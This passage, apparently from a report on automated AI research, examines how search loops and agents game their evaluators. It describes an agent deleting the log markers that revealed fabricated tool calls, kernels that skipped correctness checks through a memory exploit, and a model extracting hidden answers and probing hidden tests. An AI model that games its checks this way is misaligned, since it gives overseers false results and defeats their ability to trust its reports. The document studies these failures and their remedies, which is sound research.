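A more decisive test would take a lot of computing. Suppose that final scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. Each improver would then need eight runs for a true difference of 0.01 to be twice its standard error. The main search took eight days for about 100 steps, so 16 runs of 50 steps would take about 64 days in sequence, or the same amount of computing in parallel. Cheaper models might reduce the cost. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes early work towards a system in which open models would do most of the search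 and stronger models would guide it, though co-author Nic Lane calls the finding so far "a narrow result".

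## How search exploits or is misled by its evaluator

An agent that can rewrite its own code can also rewrite the code that reports its results. One agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine did this and earned a perfect score without fixing the fault it was supposed to fix. Evaluator gaming means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. When this happens in training, it is called reward hacking, though many researchers use "reward hacking" for both. Random error and badly designed tests can also mislead a search, and they need different remedies.

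### Luck, mistakes and gaming

A search that times many equally fast kernels once each will pick the one that happened to record the shortest time and report a speed-up that doesn't exist. Timing that kernel again reveals this error, known as the winner's curse.

Other errors are the same on every run. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of Python repairs on which the Darwin Gödel Machine was tested, includes a task to make a diagram tool read type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name appears nowhere in the task. A correct solution that uses another name will therefore always fail, even if the programmer is not trying to game the tests and the search is short.

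A candidate games its evaluator by exploiting a gap in it. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the kernel benchmark, lists kernels that do no calculation. The evaluator runs a reference program, which leaves the right answer in the GPU's memory. If the candidate kernel then receives the same block of memory for its output, it can return the block untouched. The evaluator finds the right answer there and records the kernel as correct and extremely fast.

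### Why more search makes gaming worse

A way to cheat the evaluator that is too rare to turn up in a small batch of candidates is almost certain to appear in a large enough one. Real improvements grow much more slowly with batch size. Under the noisy-selection formula, going from 100 candidates to 1,000 raises the best real gain by less than a third. A cheating candidate will usually outscore the best real improvement, because a kernel that skips all the work can seem 100 times as fast.

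In an evolutionary search, the trick then spreads because the loop gives the LLM the highest-scoring programs as examples. Real improvements also get harder to find as the code gets better, while the gap in the evaluator stays just as easy to exploit.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measured how often models exploit their evaluator. Three frontier models optimised kernels and algorithms using visible tests, and the researchers scored the results on hidden tests. In 73.8% of the kernel optimisations and 46.8% of the algorithm optimisations on ALE-Bench, the visible score rose and the hidden score did not. The share of such cases grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. These figures probably overstate gaming, because a candidate can also improve only the visible score by luck, and a longer search makes this more likely.

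*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build 30 programs, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, while hidden tests combined the features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test would do both in one query. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones, and the gap grew by about 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. More search did not reliably close the gap, and among the worst cases the gap often widened.

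One agent's "compiler" was 2,900 lines of code that looked up memorised test inputs, which is plainly gaming. But Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, and much of it may be unfinished work. An agent that builds two features correctly but fails to make them work together has written a bug, and may not have been gaming the tests.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer, which combines an LLM with evolutionary search, had found kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. Sakana wanted kernels that did the same calculations as PyTorch's in less time, so the evaluator was supposed to check that each kernel was correct before timing it, but some of the kernels were never checked.

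Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, reported that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels from Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer and found that they were bogus. In its update of 22 February, reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana thanked readers for testing the kernels and explained that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company admitted that the system might still be cheating.

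The admission corrected the public claim but did not make the other kernels reliable. Of the published kernels that Wiedemann and colleagues tested, almost a quarter failed, though some of those may contain ordinary numerical errors. The case also shows how easily someone can find a false result once the code is public, whereas a company that searches for kernels privately has no outside readers to check its results.

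### The Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine's perfect score came from a side experiment on fabricated tool use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a made-up tool call and its results when its prompt contained a very long history. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed, although it had run none.

Zhang and colleagues wanted agents that stopped fabricating tool logs. To detect fabrication, they had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. A model that imitated the log would copy the markers into its own text, where a checking program could find them. An agent could earn up to one point for a log without fabrication and up to one more point if the model used tools in every call. They averaged the score over three tasks and ran the search for 150 iterations.

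One agent scored 1.67 legitimately, with changes such as removing fabricated tool calls from the model's text. Another reached the maximum score of 2.0 after two modifications. It changed its code to stop writing the markers, although the instructions said not to change them. The model could still invent tool calls, but the checking program found none because the model had no markers to copy.

Zhang and colleagues found the trick by examining the code change. They report it as a warning and do not describe a repaired check. They had already hidden the checking program from the agents, and they say gaming was more frequent without this precaution. Hiding it was not enough because the check depended on markers that the agent's own code produced. A separate program could have prevented the trick by keeping a log that the agent could not edit.

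### False speed-ups in AIDE²

AIDE² kept or discarded agents based on a private score hidden from them. Gaming the visible score does not raise the private one, so the search should tend to discard agents that do it. Srikanth and colleagues tested this on kernel tasks that were not used in the search, measuring how often an agent's speed-ups failed to hold outside the visible tests.

The reward-hacking rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final agent, compared with 39% for Weco's human-designed production agent. Reducing reward hacking was not a goal of the search, so the drop is encouraging evidence for private scoring. However, the final agent still produced false gains in about a third of cases, and 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 points out that nobody outside Weco has adequately replicated the AIDE² results.

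It is also unclear which changes helped. Noqta, citing slightly higher figures from Weco's July announcement, credits three defences that the search added: prompts that warn against overfitting, fixed checks on outputs, and the removal of statistical outliers. But the penalty for suspiciously good scores never affected a choice in the held-out runs.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified for their main search because people had filtered it so that "all tasks are solvable". *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) shows that many are not, at least from the description alone. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

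At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, as with `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One such task describes one bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from an update that fixed three.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, all of which were difficult for o3. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. An agent that solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would score about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so the leading models were already close to that score.

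A problem that no candidate can pass wastes computation but doesn't change how the candidates rank. A faulty test can distort the ranking when some candidates pass it for the wrong reason. Suppose a search uses 60 problems, ten of them faulty. Agent A solves 40 of the sound problems and none of the faulty ones. Agent B solves 38 sound problems and passes four faulty ones by guessing what the tests expect. B wins by 42 to 40, although A is better at repairing software. A search could even favor agents that add unrequested features, because some tests check for more than the problem asks.

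Models can also pass faulty tests from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, its reasoning included a setting that the tests required but the description did not mention, which it had apparently memorized from the software's release notes. A search that keeps changes that prompt such recall would raise the score without making the agent better at working on new software.

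OpenAI recommended that developers use another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken too. Models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so even if they solved every sound task, about 10 percentage points must have come from broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. Weak tests are more dangerous for a search than overly strict ones, because the search will build on the incomplete fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code.

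### When nobody knows how capable the model is

Gaming an evaluation can make a model's ability impossible to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes on half its attempts. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

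The result depends almost entirely on what METR does with these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

When a model cheats on a task, the attempt doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which assumes the model couldn't, while counting them as successes assumes it could. Discarding them avoids both assumptions but leaves no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

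METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore seems either about equal to that model or more than 20 times ahead of it, depending on how cheating is treated. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond its rivals. OpenAI supplied those scores and had the right to review METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

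Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores for stronger models. This seems to conflict with METR's result, but both can be right. A stronger model leaves fewer features unfinished, which shrinks the gap in SpecBench, but it may also be better at finding hidden answers, which is what METR counted. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

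### What the remedies cost

Repeating a measurement multiplies the computing time and reduces only random error, since a kernel that returns an old answer will do so every time. Comparing the reported time with the hardware's limits takes almost no extra computing time and catches some of the errors that repetition misses. If a chip can read 3 terabytes a second from memory, a kernel that has to read 3 gigabytes needs at least a millisecond. A reported time of 0.1 milliseconds means the kernel skipped work or the timer was wrong.

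Engineers can also block known tricks. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes an evaluator that rejects code if it contains no real kernel or changes the timing functions. The evaluator also restores the numerical precision settings, because candidates had contained code to change them. These checks take little computation, but each covers only a trick that someone has thought of. The system's prompts also discourage cheating, but it does not rely on them for enforcement. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, describes strict checks for another common trick, in which the model copies the reference program instead of writing a kernel.

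Some candidates break no rules but have little practical value. Du and colleagues automatically detected kernels that called PyTorch's own operations, but they noticed only by manual inspection that strong models were also making trivial changes. For example, a model might rewrite a simple addition as a new kernel that passes every check.

A formal proof that a new kernel or circuit is equivalent to the old one rules out every error that a correctness test could miss, as long as the proof checker is sound. The proof doesn't cover speed, so a candidate could still tamper with the timer. Rounding can make a new kernel's results differ slightly from the old one's, so engineers must decide how much difference to allow and prove that the kernel stays within that limit. Equivalence proofs don't apply to a new optimiser, because it is supposed to produce a different model.

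Asking the model to criticise its own work has given mixed results. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tested this, sometimes triggering the criticism when a score jumped suspiciously. Self-criticism cut reward hacking on kernels by 17 to 19 points in some cases, but it had no consistent effect on ALE-Bench and made the problem worse in some settings.

### How a held-out test wears out

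Private scores and held-out tests protect a search from more kinds of error, but the protection weakens with repeated use. If a held-out test has 400 true-or-false questions and reports only a total score, a program can submit a list of answers, flip one answer at a time, and keep each flip that raises the score. Each evaluation reveals one answer, so after about 400 evaluations the program has a perfect list without having read any of the questions.

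Most searches get far less information than this from each score, but the process is the same. Each time a team uses a test to keep or discard a candidate, the surviving candidate fits that test a little better, including the test's accidents and mistakes. The score then overstates how well the candidate will do elsewhere. Testing a finished candidate once does not have this effect, as long as the team does not use the result to choose another candidate.

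The private grades in AIDE² helped choose the rewrites, so Srikanth and colleagues relied on their four outside benchmarks to show that the gains generalise. If Weco used those benchmarks to choose between the final agent and the earlier version that beat it on two of them, Weco would need new benchmarks to measure the chosen agent fairly.

New tests are expensive to write. OpenAI has experts privately write tasks for one of its benchmarks, an approach it calls resource-intensive. A team can keep each test useful for longer by using it rarely and reporting only a pass or fail to the search, but the search will improve more slowly with less feedback.

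### Reviewing the winners

People can catch tricks that no rule anticipated, as they did with the missing markers and the AI CUDA Engineer. Reviewing only the winners keeps the work manageable when the edits are short, but whole programs are much harder to review. The reference solutions to SpecBench's longest tasks average 45,600 lines, which would take nearly six 40-hour weeks to read at 200 lines an hour.

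Human reviewers also miss things. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, yet the final 500 still included about 82 faulty ones. For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had both AI agents and human engineers investigate the suspicious tasks. The engineers marked 249 tasks as broken, while the agents' review marked 200. The engineers were also more than twice as likely to name weak tests as the problem. AI review is useful for finding suspicious cases, but on this evidence it would let through some incomplete fixes that people would catch.

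Even a good detector becomes less informative when a search uses it as a filter. If 100 candidates game the evaluator and the detector catches 95, the five that remain are the ones it missed, so it will detect no gaming among the survivors. METR has a similar concern about training, where a fall in visible misconduct could mean that models have learned to evade detection. A team can guard against this by keeping one detector out of the search and using it only to measure how often gaming occurs, though the search may then keep some candidates that this detector would have caught.

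## Research judgement, which has no agreed automatic score

Someone who reviews a winning kernel only has to decide whether it is correct and fast. Much of AI research calls for harder decisions, such as which question to study, whether a result means what it seems to mean, whether other people will be able to maintain a piece of code, and whether a model is safe in situations no benchmark covers.

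Some of these decisions have a score, but it is slow or expensive to obtain, as with an architecture at full size. A laboratory can find out whether code is maintainable by recording how long people spend changing it over the next few years.

Choosing a research question has no agreed score, because experts disagree about the quality of even finished work. The AI conference NeurIPS measured this disagreement in 2014 and 2021 by giving the same papers to two committees. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted. This is better than chance, but not by a wide margin, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on 37.5% of them (2 × 0.25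 × 0.75).

### Weak-to-strong supervision

Anthropic has published two studies in which Claude agents worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked agents to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, and in the main task they judged which of two chat replies was better. The score was

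performance gap recovered = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*),

where *w* is the weak teacher's performance, *s* is the student's after training on the teacher's labels, and *c* is what the student would achieve with correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and correct labels would bring the student to 80%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 0.97. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

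The comparison favours the agents. Two researchers working eight hours a day for a week would have worked 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The researchers also tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and build on the researchers' code. The agents could submit predictions for scoring without limit, and some used this to extract correct labels by changing one answer and checking how the score changed.

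Results on new data are therefore better evidence than the 0.97. Import AI's *Automating alignment research; safety study of a Chinese model; HiFloat4* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score is still twice the human baseline. The researchers could adjust the method's settings for each new dataset but not the method itself. Another of the agents' methods worked on mathematics but failed on coding because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

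In the only test at production scale, the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that they had not drawn out the model's own preferences well enough for the method to use.

People had supplied the score and put a lot of work into making it hard to exploit. In the coding data, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, so that a problem's difficulty would not reveal whether a solution was correct. The agents found other shortcuts that the researchers had not predicted. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

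### Ten failures that people had already defined

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten problems in turn, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each method the agents proposed trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.

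The researchers chose three to five benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, the evaluator measured the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, then calculated the fraction of it that a method closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 27%. The evaluator also disqualified any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

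The agents made progress on all ten failures. In every case, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark unknown to the agents. The gains persisted when the researchers applied a leading method for each failure to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The methods also did better than no treatment in almost every test with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour over a multi-turn conversation. But the gains did not generalise when agents worked with only one benchmark, so the success depended on people having assembled several different measurements of the same failure.

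Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each writing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers could not test or revise their ideas, and on three failures no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy scores, while there were only about four human ideas per failure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct comparison, and it is stronger evidence that scored trials are valuable than that the agents have better ideas.

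They also tested whether agents benefit from human guidance, and found that 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The weak-to-strong study had found that assigning each agent a different broad direction sped up the search and kept the agents from all trying similar things. Whichever result holds more widely, both are about how to approach a problem that people had already chosen and scored, so neither shows whether an agent can choose the problem.

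Some safety failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, so agents have no score to improve. Others can be scored, but they may appear only when an agent works for days, so each measurement is slow. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect that progress on these slower problems may fall behind capability, where feedback is easier to get.

### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research questions that had no automatic score. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade its answer as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot find the answer online, and its graders have spent months on the same question. The study used two papers, one on how language models adopt personas and how people can control them, and the other on detecting when a model for tabular data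 receives data that differ from what it was set up to handle.

Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate funds for GPUs. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired GPU machines that kept crashing. People fixed a fault in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but did none of the research engineering. The authors gave the agents' two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

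The agent working on tables tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and wrote a paper arguing that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent working on personas had planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours, but it settled on the first after five hours, having seen some positive results from it. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

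Each agent could send its draft to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. Over about fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but the drafts needed better experiments or a fresh start. The agents could find out what was wrong with a paper, but they could not tell which fault mattered most or how to fix it.

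Claude Opus 4.8 also powered the agents that succeeded on all ten alignment failures. This suggests that having an automatic score explains much of the difference in results, as verifier's law would predict. But the standards for success also differed, since improving on an untrained model is easier than writing an original paper for a leading conference.

The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the answers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold and saw most of the same faults, so the weakness was not limited to one model. It may still shrink as models improve, because earlier pilot runs of Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning produced much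 worse papers.

### How often people step in

Agents inside AI companies normally work with people who can correct them. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. This excludes the work that is hardest to evaluate, so open-ended research probably needs more human help than the figure suggests.

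OpenAI does not separate interventions that rescued a failing experiment from those that only answered a question, so the figure does not show that the agents would have failed if left alone. The company says that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its agents produce, but this is weak evidence because an important decision can take few words. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI's goal for March 2028 as a system that could set its own research questions.

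### Code that passes the tests but is not ready to use

Maintainability is easier to study than the choice of a research question, because software projects have maintainers who accept or reject each change. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and METR estimated that these needed an average of 26 more minutes of human work, about a third of the time people had taken to do the tasks themselves.

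In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers judged 296 changes that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also judged 47 human changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To avoid counting the reviewers' inconsistency against the models, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model whose changes were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

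After the correction, the maintainers' scores were still 24 percentage points below the test scores, and about half of the changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. The agents also had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise a change after review. The gap therefore measures how much the tests leave out and should not be read as a fixed limit on what agents can do.

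### What happened when review fell behind

Human review does not seem to have been a strict bottleneck at one software company whose programmers began producing more code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company, whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with 1.5 times as many reviewers. If each reviewer could have handled only the old load, output would have stopped at 1.5 times its former level.

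Instead, the load on each reviewer doubled and the reviews became thinner:

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a comment written by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. The company shipped more while reviewing less, and these measures showed no sudden drop in quality. These results count against the simple claim that human review limits how much AI-assisted programmers can produce.

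The measures are coarse, however. A steady merge rate means little if reviewers have become more lenient, and a count of undone changes misses security flaws and code that slowly becomes harder to work with. The company also makes customer-support software, where users soon complain if a feature breaks, whereas a wrong conclusion in a research paper may go unnoticed for much longer.

Human review may not be declining everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those that did. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so it probably comes from a small number of people who submit many changes.

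### Can judgement become a score?

The failures that Kirgis and colleagues observed are the most direct evidence that judgement will remain the limit. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that even when results look good, automated research on hard-to-supervise questions could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers could then be confident that an unsafe model was safe, even if no agent had tried to deceive them.

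The opposing view is that much of what people call judgement could be captured by a score, but nobody has built one yet. Wen and colleagues question whether agents need research taste at all. They suggest that if taste just means picking directions that turn out well, trying a diverse set of directions might work equally well. That is plausible when each direction can be scored quickly, but it does not help an agent choose between questions whose value people dispute. Even with scores, agents that explored a wider range of ideas did not get better results in the study of ten failures.

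A rubric turns one broad judgement into several narrow ones. In 2025, METR used a simple rubric of five possible faults, such as missing tests or poor documentation, and counted a pull request with any of them as not ready to merge. This rule is demanding because an agent that avoids each fault 80% of the time, independently of the others, would avoid all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

Adding up points is more forgiving, but can hide a fatal fault. Suppose a rubric for research papers gives one point for each of ten qualities. A paper whose data cannot support its conclusion might still score nine. Kirgis and colleagues saw a similar problem in the AI reviews. The reviews listed the most damaging faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all much the same weight. A rubric could give no points to a paper with a fatal fault, but somebody has to decide which faults are fatal.

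Some evidence also suggests that a search can use a model judge as its evaluator. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using Petri's AI audits as the score. Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best reached 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The 65% may be inflated because the early version had already received some alignment training and the search used the same audit as its score. It also covers only ten known failures.

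Another of their experiments shows that a judge's score can rise without a clear improvement in audit results. An LLM judge rejected any method it did not rate novel enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. In the Petri audits, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner propose training a model to predict the results of expensive experiments before anyone runs them. Even rough predictions could be valuable. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 ideas but can test only ten, and its tests are accurate. If it picks ten at random, the noisy-selection formula gives an expected gain of about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for the best one. If it picks the ten with the highest predicted gains, and its predictions have a correlation of only 0.3 with the true gains,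 those ten will average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean and the best will reach about 2.3. But prediction helps only when the experiment would eventually give a clear result, and it cannot settle whether the question was worth asking.

### Checking the judge

A laboratory can measure a judge's inconsistency by showing it the same work several times, and its excessive strictness by including work known to be good, as METR did with its human changes. The sample needs bad work as well as good. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations correctly rejected both papers, but a program that rejected everything would have done the same. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether their reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

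A judge's reliability also depends on the share of good papers among those it receives. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of good papers and 10% of bad ones. If agents write 1,000 papers and only 20 are good, the judge will accept 16 good papers and 98 bad ones, so just 14% of the papers it accepts will be good. A laboratory should therefore test a judge on the kind of work it will receive, in which good papers may be rare.

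We should not expect an automated judge to agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. Two NeurIPS committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, so a judge that differed from one committee that often would be about as reliable as a second committee. Averaging the judgements of several experts gives a steadier standard but costs more.

A judge that passes these checks may still fail once a search starts to optimise against it, so the winners also need testing by an evaluator that was not used in the search. Petri was such an evaluator in the main study of ten failures, where the researchers did not use its results to select anything, but not in the work on Claude Opus 4.8, where Petri was the optimisation target.

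Comparison with experts cannot reveal mistakes that the experts share, and those are the mistakes that concern Bowkis and colleagues. Only evidence from outside the review can reveal them, and it may take months to arrive. Examples include a failed replication and a method that stops working in a larger model.

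## Whether the gains compound

A better tile size speeds up one kernel and does nothing to help find the next improvement. The argument that automated improvements will nevertheless compound has four premises:

1. Search loops can work on a large share of AI development.
2. The gains they find still help when a company builds its next model.
3. The next model is better at finding further gains.
4. No fixed input, such as computing power, manufacturing time or human judgement, caps the process.

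### How much of the work a search can reach

Suppose search loops make 80% of a laboratory's work 50 times as fast and leave the rest as it was. By Amdahl's law, the whole then runs

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/50) = 1 / 0.216 ≈ 4.6

times as fast. Even if the 80% took no time at all, the whole could never exceed 5 times its old speed. Past a certain point, a laboratory gains much more by extending the search to new kinds of work than by speeding up the work it already covers:

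| Share of the work sped up | 10 times as fast | 50 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 14.5 | 20 |

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share. The closest is from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, in which Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The index also includes work that has no automatic score, so it does not measure what search loops can do.

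If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did it instantly, the company would work only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Any larger speed-up would have to come from Claude's help with the work that people lead.

### Carrying gains into the next model

Some gains carry over to new models or hardware better than others. Karpathy's agent found training changes on a 12-layer model that also helped a 24-layer one. But most kernels tuned for one Intel GPU ran slower on a second GPU than kernels tuned for the second. Similarly, a scaffold written for one language model sometimes lowered another's score.

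Such losses can stop gains from accumulating. Suppose a company finds improvements worth 10% in each generation but loses half of its accumulated gains whenever it moves to the next. Its total gain will level off at about 20%, because by then it loses as much in each move as the new search adds.

AlphaEvolve's developers acknowledge that its feedback loop brings only moderate gains after months of delay. If each cycle took six months and cut training time by another 1%, ten cycles would take five years and save less than 10% in total. The loop would need larger gains or much shorter cycles to change the pace of AI development.

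Newer models are better at finding gains, as Anthropic's training-code task showed. However, they benefit from more computing power and human research, so earlier automated gains may have contributed little to their improvement. The equal-budget test isolates the contribution of those earlier gains, but its results so far are mixed and come from small experiments on scaffolds.

### When software progress accelerates

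Software efficiency is the inverse of the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) says that the training time needed to match GPT-2 in predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore doubled about nine and a half times, or about once every nine months.

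Let *R* be cumulative research effort, all the research that anyone has done on the software so far. A simple growth model assumes that

*A* = *R*^*r*,

where *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles. If ideas get harder to find quickly, *r* is small.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that software twice as efficient lets them do twice as much research per year. The rate of research is then proportional to *A*, so

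d*R*/d*t* = *k* · *R*^*r*,

where *k* is a constant. Each doubling of *R* takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before it. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and growth slows down. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is 1.2, each takes 13% less time, and growth accelerates.

If *r* is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, the model predicts infinitely many doublings in less than four years. No real system could do that, so some limit missing from the equation would have to take effect first. In this model, Good's intelligence explosion requires *r* to stay above 1 long enough to matter.

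Cunningham and colleagues use a more general version, in which AI need not do all the research. They work with elasticities: if a 1% rise in one quantity raises another by 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5. Let *C* be the capabilities of AI systems. Software progress sustains its own acceleration if

(effect of *A* on new discoveries) + (effect of *C* on new discoveries) × (effect of *A* on *C*) > 1,

where each effect is an elasticity. The first term shows whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The product is the feedback loop through AI, in which better software produces a more capable model that then finds more improvements. In the simple model the first term is 1 − 1/*r* and the product is 1, so the sum exceeds 1 exactly when *r* does.

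Published estimates of the first term are below 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite three studies. Bloom and colleagues (2020) found the term well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and two studies of software and AI found that past discoveries alone would not sustain acceleration. Sustained acceleration would therefore require the loop through AI to make up the difference.

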